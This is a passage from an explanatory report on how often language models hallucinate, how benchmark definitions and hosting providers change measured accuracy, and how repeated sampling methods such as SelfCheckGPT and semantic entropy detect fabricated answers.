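| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Claude and GPT-5.2 got the same opening questions with and without search, so their results are better evidence of the effect of search than the FACTS scores are. Search halved Claude's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, which moved Claude from behind GPT-5.2 to ahead of it. But search didn't improve GPT-5.2's answers to legal questions or Claude's coding.

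Search eliminated most citations of wrong or nonexistent sources, but a smaller proportion of errors in reporting what sources contain. On the research questions, the share of claims citing a wrong or nonexistent source fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Misreporting of what the source contains fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. A reader who confirms that a cited paper exists therefore still knows little about whether the claim reports it accurately.

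This is partly because many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the models couldn't open from their search results. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopaedia-like pages, while GPT more often cited research papers. Claude's lower rate may therefore be partly due to citing sources that are easier to read, which is sensible but a different skill from reading a hard paper accurately.

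In a check of only about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about content, and the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

### Errors carried forward

In a conversation, a model generates each answer from text that includes its earlier answers. If its first answer cites a paper that doesn't exist, it can use that paper as a source in its second.

Fan and colleagues counted how many false references from the first turn appeared again later in the research conversations.

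| Model | False references | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

GPT-5.2 produced far fewer false references than GPT-5 but repeated twice as many of them. Error rates rose from turn to turn on the legal, research and medical questions. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes.

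The evidence for that explanation is incomplete. A model might invent the same reference twice because its weights make that reference likely, whether or not the earlier answer is in its context. Asking the follow-up question in a new conversation would show whether the earlier answer matters. Nearly four in five of GPT-5.2's false references were never repeated, and the share was higher for the other models, so simple repetition can't account for most later errors. The follow-up questions may also have been harder.

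In coding conversations, by contrast, later turns had fewer errors. These conversations tended to start with a broad request and narrow to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to make things up. Starting a new chat is therefore a reasonable precaution when a model starts citing things that don't exist, but a long conversation isn't a problem in itself.

### Questions about the news

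Chatbots that answer questions about current events can usually search the web. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) coordinated a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, according to the EBU and BBC. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports major inaccuracies, such as invented details and outdated information, in 20% of answers. When minor problems are included, the share of answers with a problem rises to 81%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The error rate for the same set of answers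 is therefore 20%, 45% or 81%, depending on what counts as an error.

Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. Sourcing was a significant problem in 72% of its answers, so only about 4% had significant problems but none with sourcing. For each of the other three assistants, the sourcing figure was below 25%. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, came first in the FACTS search test in December 2025. Even a single model could get both results, because FACTS grades the answer and not the attribution.

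An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news. ASIS International puts the figure eight months later at 37%, a clear improvement. Both figures date from 2025, and the assistants have changed a great deal since then, so neither is a reliable guide to the current error rate.

### How length multiplies errors

Suppose each claim in an answer has probability e of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with n claims is free of errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is

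1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% and 50 claims, that is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

| Claims in the answer | 0.1% of claims wrong | 1% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

Errors in real answers are not independent. A model that mistakes one person for another may get the birthplace, employer and career all wrong. At a 1% error rate, answers with 50 claims contain half an error on average. Those errors could affect as few as 1% of answers, if every claim in those answers were wrong, or as many as 50%, if no answer contained more than one error.

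This arithmetic can make a reported error rate look more or less serious. Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the FACTS document tasks, where a single unsupported claim fails the whole response. If each response contained 20 claims, an error rate of less than 2% per claim would produce that result. HalluHard measures errors per claim, so the share of answers containing at least one error is higher than the rates it reports. Answers in Fan and colleagues' trial of the judge averaged about 12 claims. At that length, Claude's 29.6% failure rate on research questions with search would leave only one or two answers in a hundred free of errors, if the errors were independent.

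A model can therefore look more reliable per answer simply by writing less. Someone who needs one number should ask for one number.

### Three models in different orders

FACTS and HalluHard both tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives failure rates, in percent, under several definitions of failure, so lower is better in every row. The "wrong answer" rows leave out abstentions. GPT-5's HalluHard figures are for its reasoning mode.

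| Test and kind of failure | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS memory, no correct answer | 24 | 44 | 69 |
| FACTS memory, wrong answer | 22 | 31 | 56 |
| FACTS search, no correct answer | 16 | 22 | 27 |
| FACTS search, wrong answer | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| FACTS document, failed response | 31 | 30 | 38 |
| HalluHard without search, average | 62 | 65 | 60 |
| HalluHard, coding only | 32 | 41 | 26 |

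Claude is last in four rows and first in the other three. Its weakness at recall comes from the model rather than the test, because it appears under both definitions in the memory test, and Claude also scored lowest of the three on SimpleQA, even when told to guess. Its lead in coding on HalluHard is probably real too, since all three models faced the same opening questions and the same judge, and the margin over Gemini is six points.

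Both search rows use the same responses, so the change between them comes entirely from the definition of an error. Claude declined 17% of the questions and Gemini 4%, so counting only wrong answers moves Claude from last place to a narrow first.

The image test contains a similar reversal. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68% of its responses and GPT-5 in 60%, but GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 65% and Gemini 3 Pro in 57%. Each company could truthfully advertise its model as the more accurate one by choosing the measure on which it scored higher.

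The three models' overall HalluHard figures are too close to rank them with confidence. These figures, around 60%, also can't be compared directly with the 10–13% in the FACTS search test, because HalluHard counts claims that the cited source doesn't support, including some that may be true, and the models had no search when they made them.

### Reasoning mode

Reasoning might help on tasks where a model can check its own work and hurt on tasks that forbid inference. The best test is to run the same model with reasoning on and off, which Fan and colleagues did for three models. Each cell gives the failure rate without reasoning, then with it.

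| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | All coding | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53 → 47 | 91 → 87 | 93 → 84 | 50 → 41 | 29 → 35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46 → 34 | 79 → 75 | 73 → 74 | 37 → 32 | 23 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 → 56 | 90 → 89 | 89 → 88 | 68 → 75 | 49 → 60 |

Reasoning lowered the error rates of both OpenAI models on most subjects, by up to 13 points. It made little difference to DeepSeek except in coding, where it raised the error rate. In Python, the most familiar of the four programming languages tested, all three models had higher error rates with reasoning. Each Python figure comes from only 150 responses, so any one of these increases could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain all three, although the models shared the same opening questions, so their results are not fully independent.

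More reasoning did not steadily reduce errors. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46% of claims with no reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed between 45% and 46% at every setting from low to high. Higher effort also produced answers with more references, so the total number of false claims can rise even when the failure rate per claim is stable.

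In *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' statements against artificial worlds with known facts, reasoning slightly reduced the average hallucination rate on the hardest tasks, from 19.5% to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus improved on seven of the twelve tasks, got worse on three and stayed the same on two.

The claim that reasoning harms faithfulness to a document has weaker support. Vectara points out that several reasoning models had hallucination rates above 10%, but they also differ from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in size and training, so reasoning may not explain the gap. Two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, came first and last in the FACTS document test.

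A University of Hong Kong comparison tested models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, Claude 4 Opus rose from 64 to 73 for factual accuracy but fell from 96 to 92 for faithfulness, while ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro rose from 57 to 60 and fell from 88 to 84. GPT-5 scored 100 for faithfulness both in reasoning mode and when it chose its own mode. Both declines would be consistent with reasoning making a model more likely to go beyond its text, but each may amount to only one more failed item, because the faithfulness scores of the top twelve models are all multiples of four, as they would be on a test with 25 items.

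## The same model on different services, settings and dates

In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 80% on AIME 2025, a 30-question mathematics exam, when run on Microsoft's Azure service, and 93.3% on six other hosts. These are median scores over 32 runs, so the model typically got 24 questions right on Azure and 28 on the others. Azure had an old version of vLLM, a program for running language models, which ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Willison (2025) reports in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that Microsoft fixed the fault within days and the score on Azure rose to 93.3%.

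### What a host can change

A host can save memory and money by storing a model's weights less precisely, which is called quantization. Many models come with 16-bit weights. Eight bits allow only 256 values and four bits only 16, so the host has to round. It usually gives each small group of weights its own scale, which reduces the rounding error. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, 70 at eight and 35 at four. The rounding slightly changes the probabilities the model assigns to tokens.

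The loss of accuracy is often small. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with their 8-bit versions. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On hard mathematics problems, both scored 35.6%. The much smaller Llama 3 8B dropped from 20.4% to 15.2% on the same problems. These are older models that write fairly short answers. A reasoning model writes far more before it answers, so small changes have more chances to affect the answer.

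A host sometimes runs a model at low precision because the developer released it that way. OpenAI released most of gpt-oss-120b's weights in a four-bit format, so a host that runs those weights at four bits is using their original precision.

Misused sampling settings can also distort benchmark scores. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, investigated reports of odd scores for K2 Thinking and traced a significant portion of them to this misuse, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Moonshot now enforces a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service when the model is reasoning.

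Some hosts also limit how much a model can write. If a reasoning model reaches the limit before it finishes, it may not give an answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got half its expected score or less on hard reasoning questions when run on the hosts with the tightest limits.

Two other pieces of software sit between the user and the model. The chat template adds the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and a model trained with one set of markers may do worse with another. The tool-call parser finds requests to use a tool, such as a search engine, in the model's text and converts them into commands. If the parser fails, a correct request looks like a mistake by the model. On a test of tool calls, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, while Artificial Analysis got 37% from its own copy of the model.

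A host or an app can also add a system prompt that the user never sees. The prompt may change the model's tone, how often it guesses or the facts available to it, even if everything else is the same.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to various hosts of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and to their own copies of both models. They used greedy decoding, which is usually what setting the temperature to zero does. The hosts' outputs never exactly matched those of the local copies. Cai and colleagues think the likely causes are the way graphics chips do arithmetic and differences in the hosts' software.

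Computers round as they add, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer kept only three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would equal 100, because each 0.4 would be rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would equal 101. A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and the size of the batch, the group of requests the host processes together. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a calculation.

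Tiny changes in the probabilities a model computes usually don't affect its answer. But when the two leading tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then picks a different token and continues from there. If this happened at one token in a thousand, about 63% of 1,000-token answers would diverge. Many would still reach the same conclusion in different words. A run at temperature zero is therefore only one sample, and a host may be running the right model even if its text differs from the developer's.

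### How much hosts differ

Artificial Analysis measures these differences by running a model's official weights on its own machines and giving the same tasks to each host. Its Endpoint Accuracy Index is the host's results as a percentage of the results on those machines. The index gives equal weight to 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 very hard academic questions and 25 questions about long documents. These are some of the results for gpt-oss-120b at high effort, from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

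| Host | Accuracy, as a share of the reference | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104% | $0.35 |
| CoreWeave | 100% | $0.07 |
| DeepInfra | 98% | $0.09 |
| Microsoft Azure | 97% | $0.35 |
| Cerebras | 92% | $0.76 |
| Groq | 90% | $0.32 |
| Together AI | 81% | $0.35 |
| Google Vertex | 78% | $0.21 |

Ten of the 15 hosts scored 97% or more. Bedrock's 104% is probably luck, since a host can't easily run a model better than its developer recommends. If chance can add four points, it can also take a few away, so those ten hosts are roughly tied. The gaps for Together AI and Google Vertex are probably too large for chance to explain. Price was a poor guide to accuracy, because the cheapest host matched the reference and the most expensive, Cerebras, did not. (Cerebras was by far the fastest.)

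To separate real gaps from noise, Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* repeats the tests 3 to 25 times and counts a host as matching the reference if 100% lies within the score's margin of error. Under an earlier version of this rule, most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference in August 2026.

The average can hide a serious fault. A host that scored 22% on tool calls, against 37% for the reference, would get 59% on that part, but its overall score would still be 86% if it matched the reference on the other two. Artificial Analysis chose tasks that reveal differences between hosts, though, so the gaps on everyday questions are probably smaller. The index also doesn't measure how often a model abstains or fabricates, so a host could match the reference on all three parts and still do either more or less often.

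In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b at 19 endpoints. An endpoint is one version of a model at one host, and some hosts sell several. Thirteen endpoints closely matched the reference. The other six, with labels such as "Turbo" and "FP8", averaged 5.5 points lower on a set of mathematics problems and 9 points lower on AIME 2025.

The size of that loss is doubtful. Gao and colleagues give the largest AIME gap as 12.5 points in their summary, but the scores in their results run from 41.5% to 51.0%, a gap of 9.5 points. Even the best of these scores is far below the 93.3% that most hosts reached on the same exam in August 2025, so the settings must have been very different. Gao and colleagues also attribute the loss to rounding from 16 bits to eight, but this explanation is doubtful because OpenAI released most of the model's weights in four bits. The faster endpoints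 may well be less accurate, but perhaps for another reason.

Benchmarks may miss some of the differences that users notice. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, describes checks that OpenRouter ran on billions of its customers' tool calls. They test whether a call is in valid JSON (a standard data format), whether the tool exists and whether the call fits the tool's specification. Hosts of the same model differed considerably more on these checks, and in how often the model used tools, than standard benchmarks suggest. OpenRouter published only a sample of the data, and it used the results to promote a service that picks the better hosts. The checks are also fairly lenient, since a request for the weather in the wrong city would pass all three.

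### Is it the host or the test?

Two published scores for one model can differ even when the hosts are equally good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. On a test of that length, chance typically moves the score of a single run by about three points.

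The test set-up matters much more when a model works as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, switching the software that gives the model its tools and instructions changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on a customer-service test between its own programming interface and the standard one.

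Epoch AI then changed only the host. Scores varied between hosts for every open-weight model it tried, and varied more for the recently released GLM-4.6 than for the established Qwen3. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, or applied lower output limits than they advertised. When requests for gpt-oss-120b went through OpenRouter to Amazon Bedrock, the effort setting did not get through, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same.

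Some of these gaps reflect failed requests rather than worse answers. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, so a host could lose points for being busy. Users can see when a request fails and try again, but they may not notice a wrong answer that looks right.

An intermediary such as OpenRouter may send requests for one model to different hosts unless the customer specifies a host. Suppose a company tests its old prompt on Monday, when most requests happen to go to Google Vertex, and a new prompt on Tuesday, when most go to CoreWeave. Based on the figures in the table, its score could rise from 78 to 100 even if the new prompt made no difference. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because the difference between hosts affects the whole of each run. The company would have to use the same host for both tests and record which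 one it used.

### Changes over time

Hosts often run new models badly at first. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, and the scores that put Azure at 80% date from about a week later. By 20 August, Willison reports, Groq had risen from 86.7% to 93.3%, while Amazon had slipped from 83.3% to 80.0%, a difference of one question. By September the hosts' scores were much closer together. Clark says OpenRouter has seen the same pattern with other models, as hosts gradually improve their software. A comparison made in a model's first week may therefore reflect how quickly each host got it working more than the performance customers will get a month later.

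The quality of a model's answers can also vary on the developer's own service. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three bugs had made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer documents, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the software discard the most probable token. Because the bugs affected only some requests, two customers using the same model on the same day could have received answers of very different quality.

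Developers also change models on purpose. In an early study cited by Cai and colleagues, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT's models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. But half of the numbers were prime, so a model would score about 50% by giving the same answer every time. The drop could mean that the newer version mostly gave one answer, with little change in mathematical ability. Either way, it was a large change for anyone relying on the answers.

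### Checking a host from outside

Customers can't inspect a host's weights, but they can compare its answers with those of a trusted reference, such as the developer's own service. The comparison has to cover many samples because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, did this for a DeepSeek model. They sent each host 12 fixed prompts, 50 times each, and asked for a single token. They then compared how often each answer came up with the probabilities from DeepSeek's official service. Their measure builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where q(x) is the host's probability of answer x and p(x) is the reference's:

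D = Σ q(x) × ln(q(x) / p(x))

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. In the earlier example of the conference city, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 made "Vienna" more likely and the other two cities less likely. A host that made this change by mistake would have a divergence of about 0.09.

Wu and colleagues tested the official service against itself, and it scored almost exactly zero after a correction for chance. The six other hosts scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and chance could not plausibly explain any of these results. The scores had little detectable connection with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. A host can differ from the reference without giving worse answers. If the conference was in Vienna, for example, the host with the wrong temperature would be right more often than the reference. The scores also don't identify the cause of a difference.

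*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) used requests for random numbers and strings instead. Models are bad at producing random output, and their biases work as a kind of fingerprint. The method could tell the two hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs running the same open-weight model.

They also simulated a host that secretly sent 30% of requests to a different model. With 80 queries, the method detected this 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. The 85% covers only the 218 of 272 pairs of models that were different enough to test, and many of the other 54 pairs were closely related models. A cheaper model from the same family, an obvious substitute, could therefore be among the hardest to detect.

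Quantization can be even harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of 8-bit models from that of the originals, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of many samples worked for some larger models, though it failed when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version. Software differences could also make an honest host fail the test. Token probabilities give a much clearer signal, but many hosts don't provide them and the auditor needs a reference copy of the model.

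A customer who mainly cares about results can test them directly. Moonshot's Kimi Vendor Verifier has six tests, five of them public. It first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then tests image reading, mathematics, tool calls and coding. Moonshot publishes its own service's scores for comparison, including 98.4% on AIME 2025. The mathematics test requires long answers, which Moonshot says can expose quantization damage that shorter tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, so few customers will run it every week.

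All of these methods assume that a host treats test requests like any others. If it could recognise them and handle them differently, the results would not apply to ordinary requests. Cai and colleagues see more promise in chips with a protected area that can certify which software and weights are running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the system's speed by less than 3%. However, hosts would have to choose to offer this certification, and a genuine model with a faulty tool-call parser could still pass.

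## Repeating a prompt to find fabricated answers

Auditors can learn about a host by sending it the same prompt many times, and users can do the same to help them decide whether to trust an answer. A model that has learned a fact well gives it a high probability, so nearly every sample contains it. If the model has learned nothing about the subject, many answers may be about equally likely, and each sample may contain a different one.

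In May 2025, OpenAI's researchers repeatedly asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and it guessed 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Any one of these answers would have looked fine by itself, but someone who saw all three could tell that at least two were wrong without knowing the real date.

If a model picked dates evenly at random, two guesses would match only once in 365 tries, so asking twice would nearly always expose a guess. Real guesses probably match more often, because some dates, such as 1 January, are more common in text.

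Disagreement between repeated answers reveals an error but doesn't correct it. In ten other trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one, so taking the more common answer would not have helped.

### Majority agreement

The simplest method is to send the same prompt several times, count how often each answer appears, and accept the most common one if it appears often enough. To find a birthday, a program might send the prompt ten times and require at least eight matching dates. If no date appears eight times, the program gives no answer or looks the date up.

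Longer answers rarely match word for word, so they need a looser comparison. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) draws five responses at a temperature of 0.7 and breaks each into separate claims. For every pair of responses, it divides the number of claims they share by the total number of distinct claims in the pair. If two responses share three claims and each makes one other claim that the other doesn't, their agreement is 3/5, or 0.6.

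### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks a long answer one sentence at a time. The model writes the main answer at temperature 0, then answers the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1. A program compares each sentence of the main answer with all 20 samples and, in most versions of the method, scores it from 0 (consistent with the samples) to 1 (probably invented).

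They tried five kinds of comparison:

- Similarity: how closely the sentence resembles the nearest sentence in each sample.
- Questions: whether multiple-choice questions based on the sentence get the same answers from the samples as from the main answer.
- Rare words: whether the sentence contains words that seldom appear in the samples.
- Contradiction: how likely each sample is to contradict the sentence, according to a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text implies or contradicts another.
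- Prompting: whether a language model, shown a sample, replies that it supports the sentence.

Prompting a model to say whether each sample supports a sentence from the main answer worked best. Each "yes" counts as 0, each "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If the main answer gives a politician's birthplace as Leeds, and the model answers "no" for 15 of the 20 samples and "yes" for the other five, the sentence scores 0.75.

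### Semantic entropy

The answers "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1.
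2. Put two answers in the same group only if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

In the main tests, a second language model, GPT-3.5, judged entailment. It took the question into account, because "Paris" entails that Paris is the capital of France only when it answers a question like "What is the capital of France?"

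If p(c) is the probability that an answer has meaning c, semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

In the full version, the program calculates p(c) from the token probabilities of the answers in each group. In the discrete version, p(c) is the group's share of the samples. The discrete version performed about as well and needs only the text of the answers.

Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The groups' shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their terms in the sum are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23. These add up to 1.28 nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm.

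| How ten samples divide by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.28 |
| 4 and six single answers | 1.75 |
| Ten single answers | 2.30 |

Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely answers, about 1.4 for the 9–1 split and 3.6 for the 4–3–2–1 split. The third and fourth rows have the same majority share, 40%, but entropy also reflects how scattered the other six answers are.

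The highest possible value rises with the number of samples, from 1.61 with five to 2.30 with ten, so a warning threshold chosen for ten samples is wrong for five.

An example from Farquhar and colleagues shows why reading a single answer isn't enough. Llama 2 Chat 70B's main answer described the protein STARD10 as a negative regulator of the mTOR pathway. Other samples described it as regulating the cell's skeleton, a step in the formation of egg and sperm cells, and the breakdown of fat in the liver. All four answers are fluent and specific, but each gives the protein a different role. The reference answer is that STARD10 transports lipids.

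### Splitting long answers into claims

Two biographies of the same person almost never entail each other, because each includes details that the other leaves out. Ten biographies would therefore form ten groups and get a score of 2.30, whether their facts were right or wrong. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports that the discrete version can give constant values on long answers.

The solution is to check one claim at a time. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. A language model extracted 150 factual claims from the biographies and, for each claim, wrote six questions it might answer. For the claim "She studied chemistry at Leeds", the questions might include "What subject did she study?" and "Which university did she attend?"

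GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The program calculated the semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim, then averaged the results over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a word or phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program assigned the maximum uncertainty.

Asking the model questions keeps the samples on the same fact. If the model instead rewrote each sentence several times, one version might describe the person's family and the next their career, which would show only that the model could have chosen a different topic. However, writing good questions was the hardest step and the main source of mistakes.

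Of the 150 claims, 45 were false. Semantic entropy was better at finding them than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But it took a lot of computing, because each claim needed 18 new answers, or about 130 for a typical one-paragraph biography.

Someone checking a chatbot by hand can use a shorter version. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) recommend prompts about a single fact. If a summary contains five figures, asking for each one separately shows which change.

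### The original results

Both methods did well in their first tests, on models that are now several generations old. Manakul and colleagues used 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, that GPT-3 had written. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences in them at least partly inaccurate.

The measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, not the AUROC. For finding inaccurate sentences, guessing scores 73, the percentage of sentences that were inaccurate, and a perfect detector scores 100. The prompting method scored 93.4, the contradiction method 92.5, and the best method using GPT-3's own token probabilities 87.5. Recognising the accurate sentences was harder, with prompting scoring 67 and guessing 27.

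Farquhar and colleagues tested short answers from six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, which means that a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one in about four out of five pairs. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the models' internal activity. Asking the model for the probability that its answer was true scored 0.70.

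These tests counted every wrong answer, including those that a model had learned from mistaken text and would repeat each time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. It should therefore score somewhat higher than 0.79 on confabulations alone.

### Two answers from newer models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a check that takes much less computation. Each of four models answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. The same model then received the question with both answers and judged whether they were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

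The share of wrong answers is again the accuracy minus the net score. Without the check, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 71% and a net score of 43, so it answered 28% of the questions wrongly. With the check, its accuracy was 61% and its net score was 52, so it answered 9% wrongly.

| Model | Wrong without the check | Wrong with it | Correct without the check | Correct with it | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
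| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% | 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% | 7 points |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% | 13 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% | 3 points |

The consistency check eliminated about two thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, but only a third of Claude's. Claude had already declined to answer a third of the questions, and those may have included many on which its answers would have varied. The remaining wrong answers had passed the check, so most were probably errors the model made twice.

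The check lowered accuracy by withholding some right answers. A model that has learned a fact imperfectly can give it only some of the time. Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that sometimes names the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a closely related wrong one. When two samples differ in this way, the system abstains even if the first was correct. The check withheld 27% of Grok's right answers, 14% each of Gemini's and GPT-5's, and 8% of Claude's.

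Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. For Gemini, the check replaced 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones with abstentions in every 100 questions. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, the check raises Gemini's score when a wrong answer loses more than about half a point. For the other three models, that threshold is between 0.2 and 0.4 points.

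Among the answers that the system did give, the share that was correct rose from 72% to 87% for Gemini, from 53% to 75% for GPT-5, from 51% to 71% for Grok and from 55% to 63% for Claude. Even so, more than a third of Claude's consistent answers were wrong. SimpleQA is a hard test, and agreement should be a better sign of a correct answer on everyday questions.

A second answer can also help when a model can't abstain. When the prompt asked for a best guess, Kalai and colleagues had each model choose the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points.

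### Later tests of semantic entropy

Semantic entropy has had very uneven results since its first tests. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four small models on TriviaQA, one of the original question sets. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, also used TriviaQA, with two small models compressed to four bits to imitate use on a phone or laptop. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) gives separate scores for eight question sets. Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *BEACON*, combined seven question sets, and Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested the much newer GPT-5.4 on seven question sets.

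| Test | What it covered | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Six older models, five question sets | 0.79 on average |
| Phillips and colleagues | Four small models, TriviaQA | 0.75 to 0.88 |
| Mittal and Mittal | Two small compressed models, TriviaQA | 0.69 and 0.89 |
| *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* | One model, eight question sets | 0.53 to 0.77 |
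| Bera and colleagues | Mistral 7B, seven question sets combined | 0.60 |
| Pawar and colleagues | GPT-5.4, seven question sets | 0.48 to 0.62 |

A score of 0.48 is no better than guessing. Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because Bera and colleagues got 0.60 with a version of Mistral 7B, one of the models in the original study.

The way a program groups answers can make a large difference. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough, rather than testing for mutual entailment. This can put answers with different facts in the same group. In one of their examples, the model answered 15 December 2021 when the right answer was 15 December 2022. Two such dates score as almost identical on a similarity measure, but neither entails the other.

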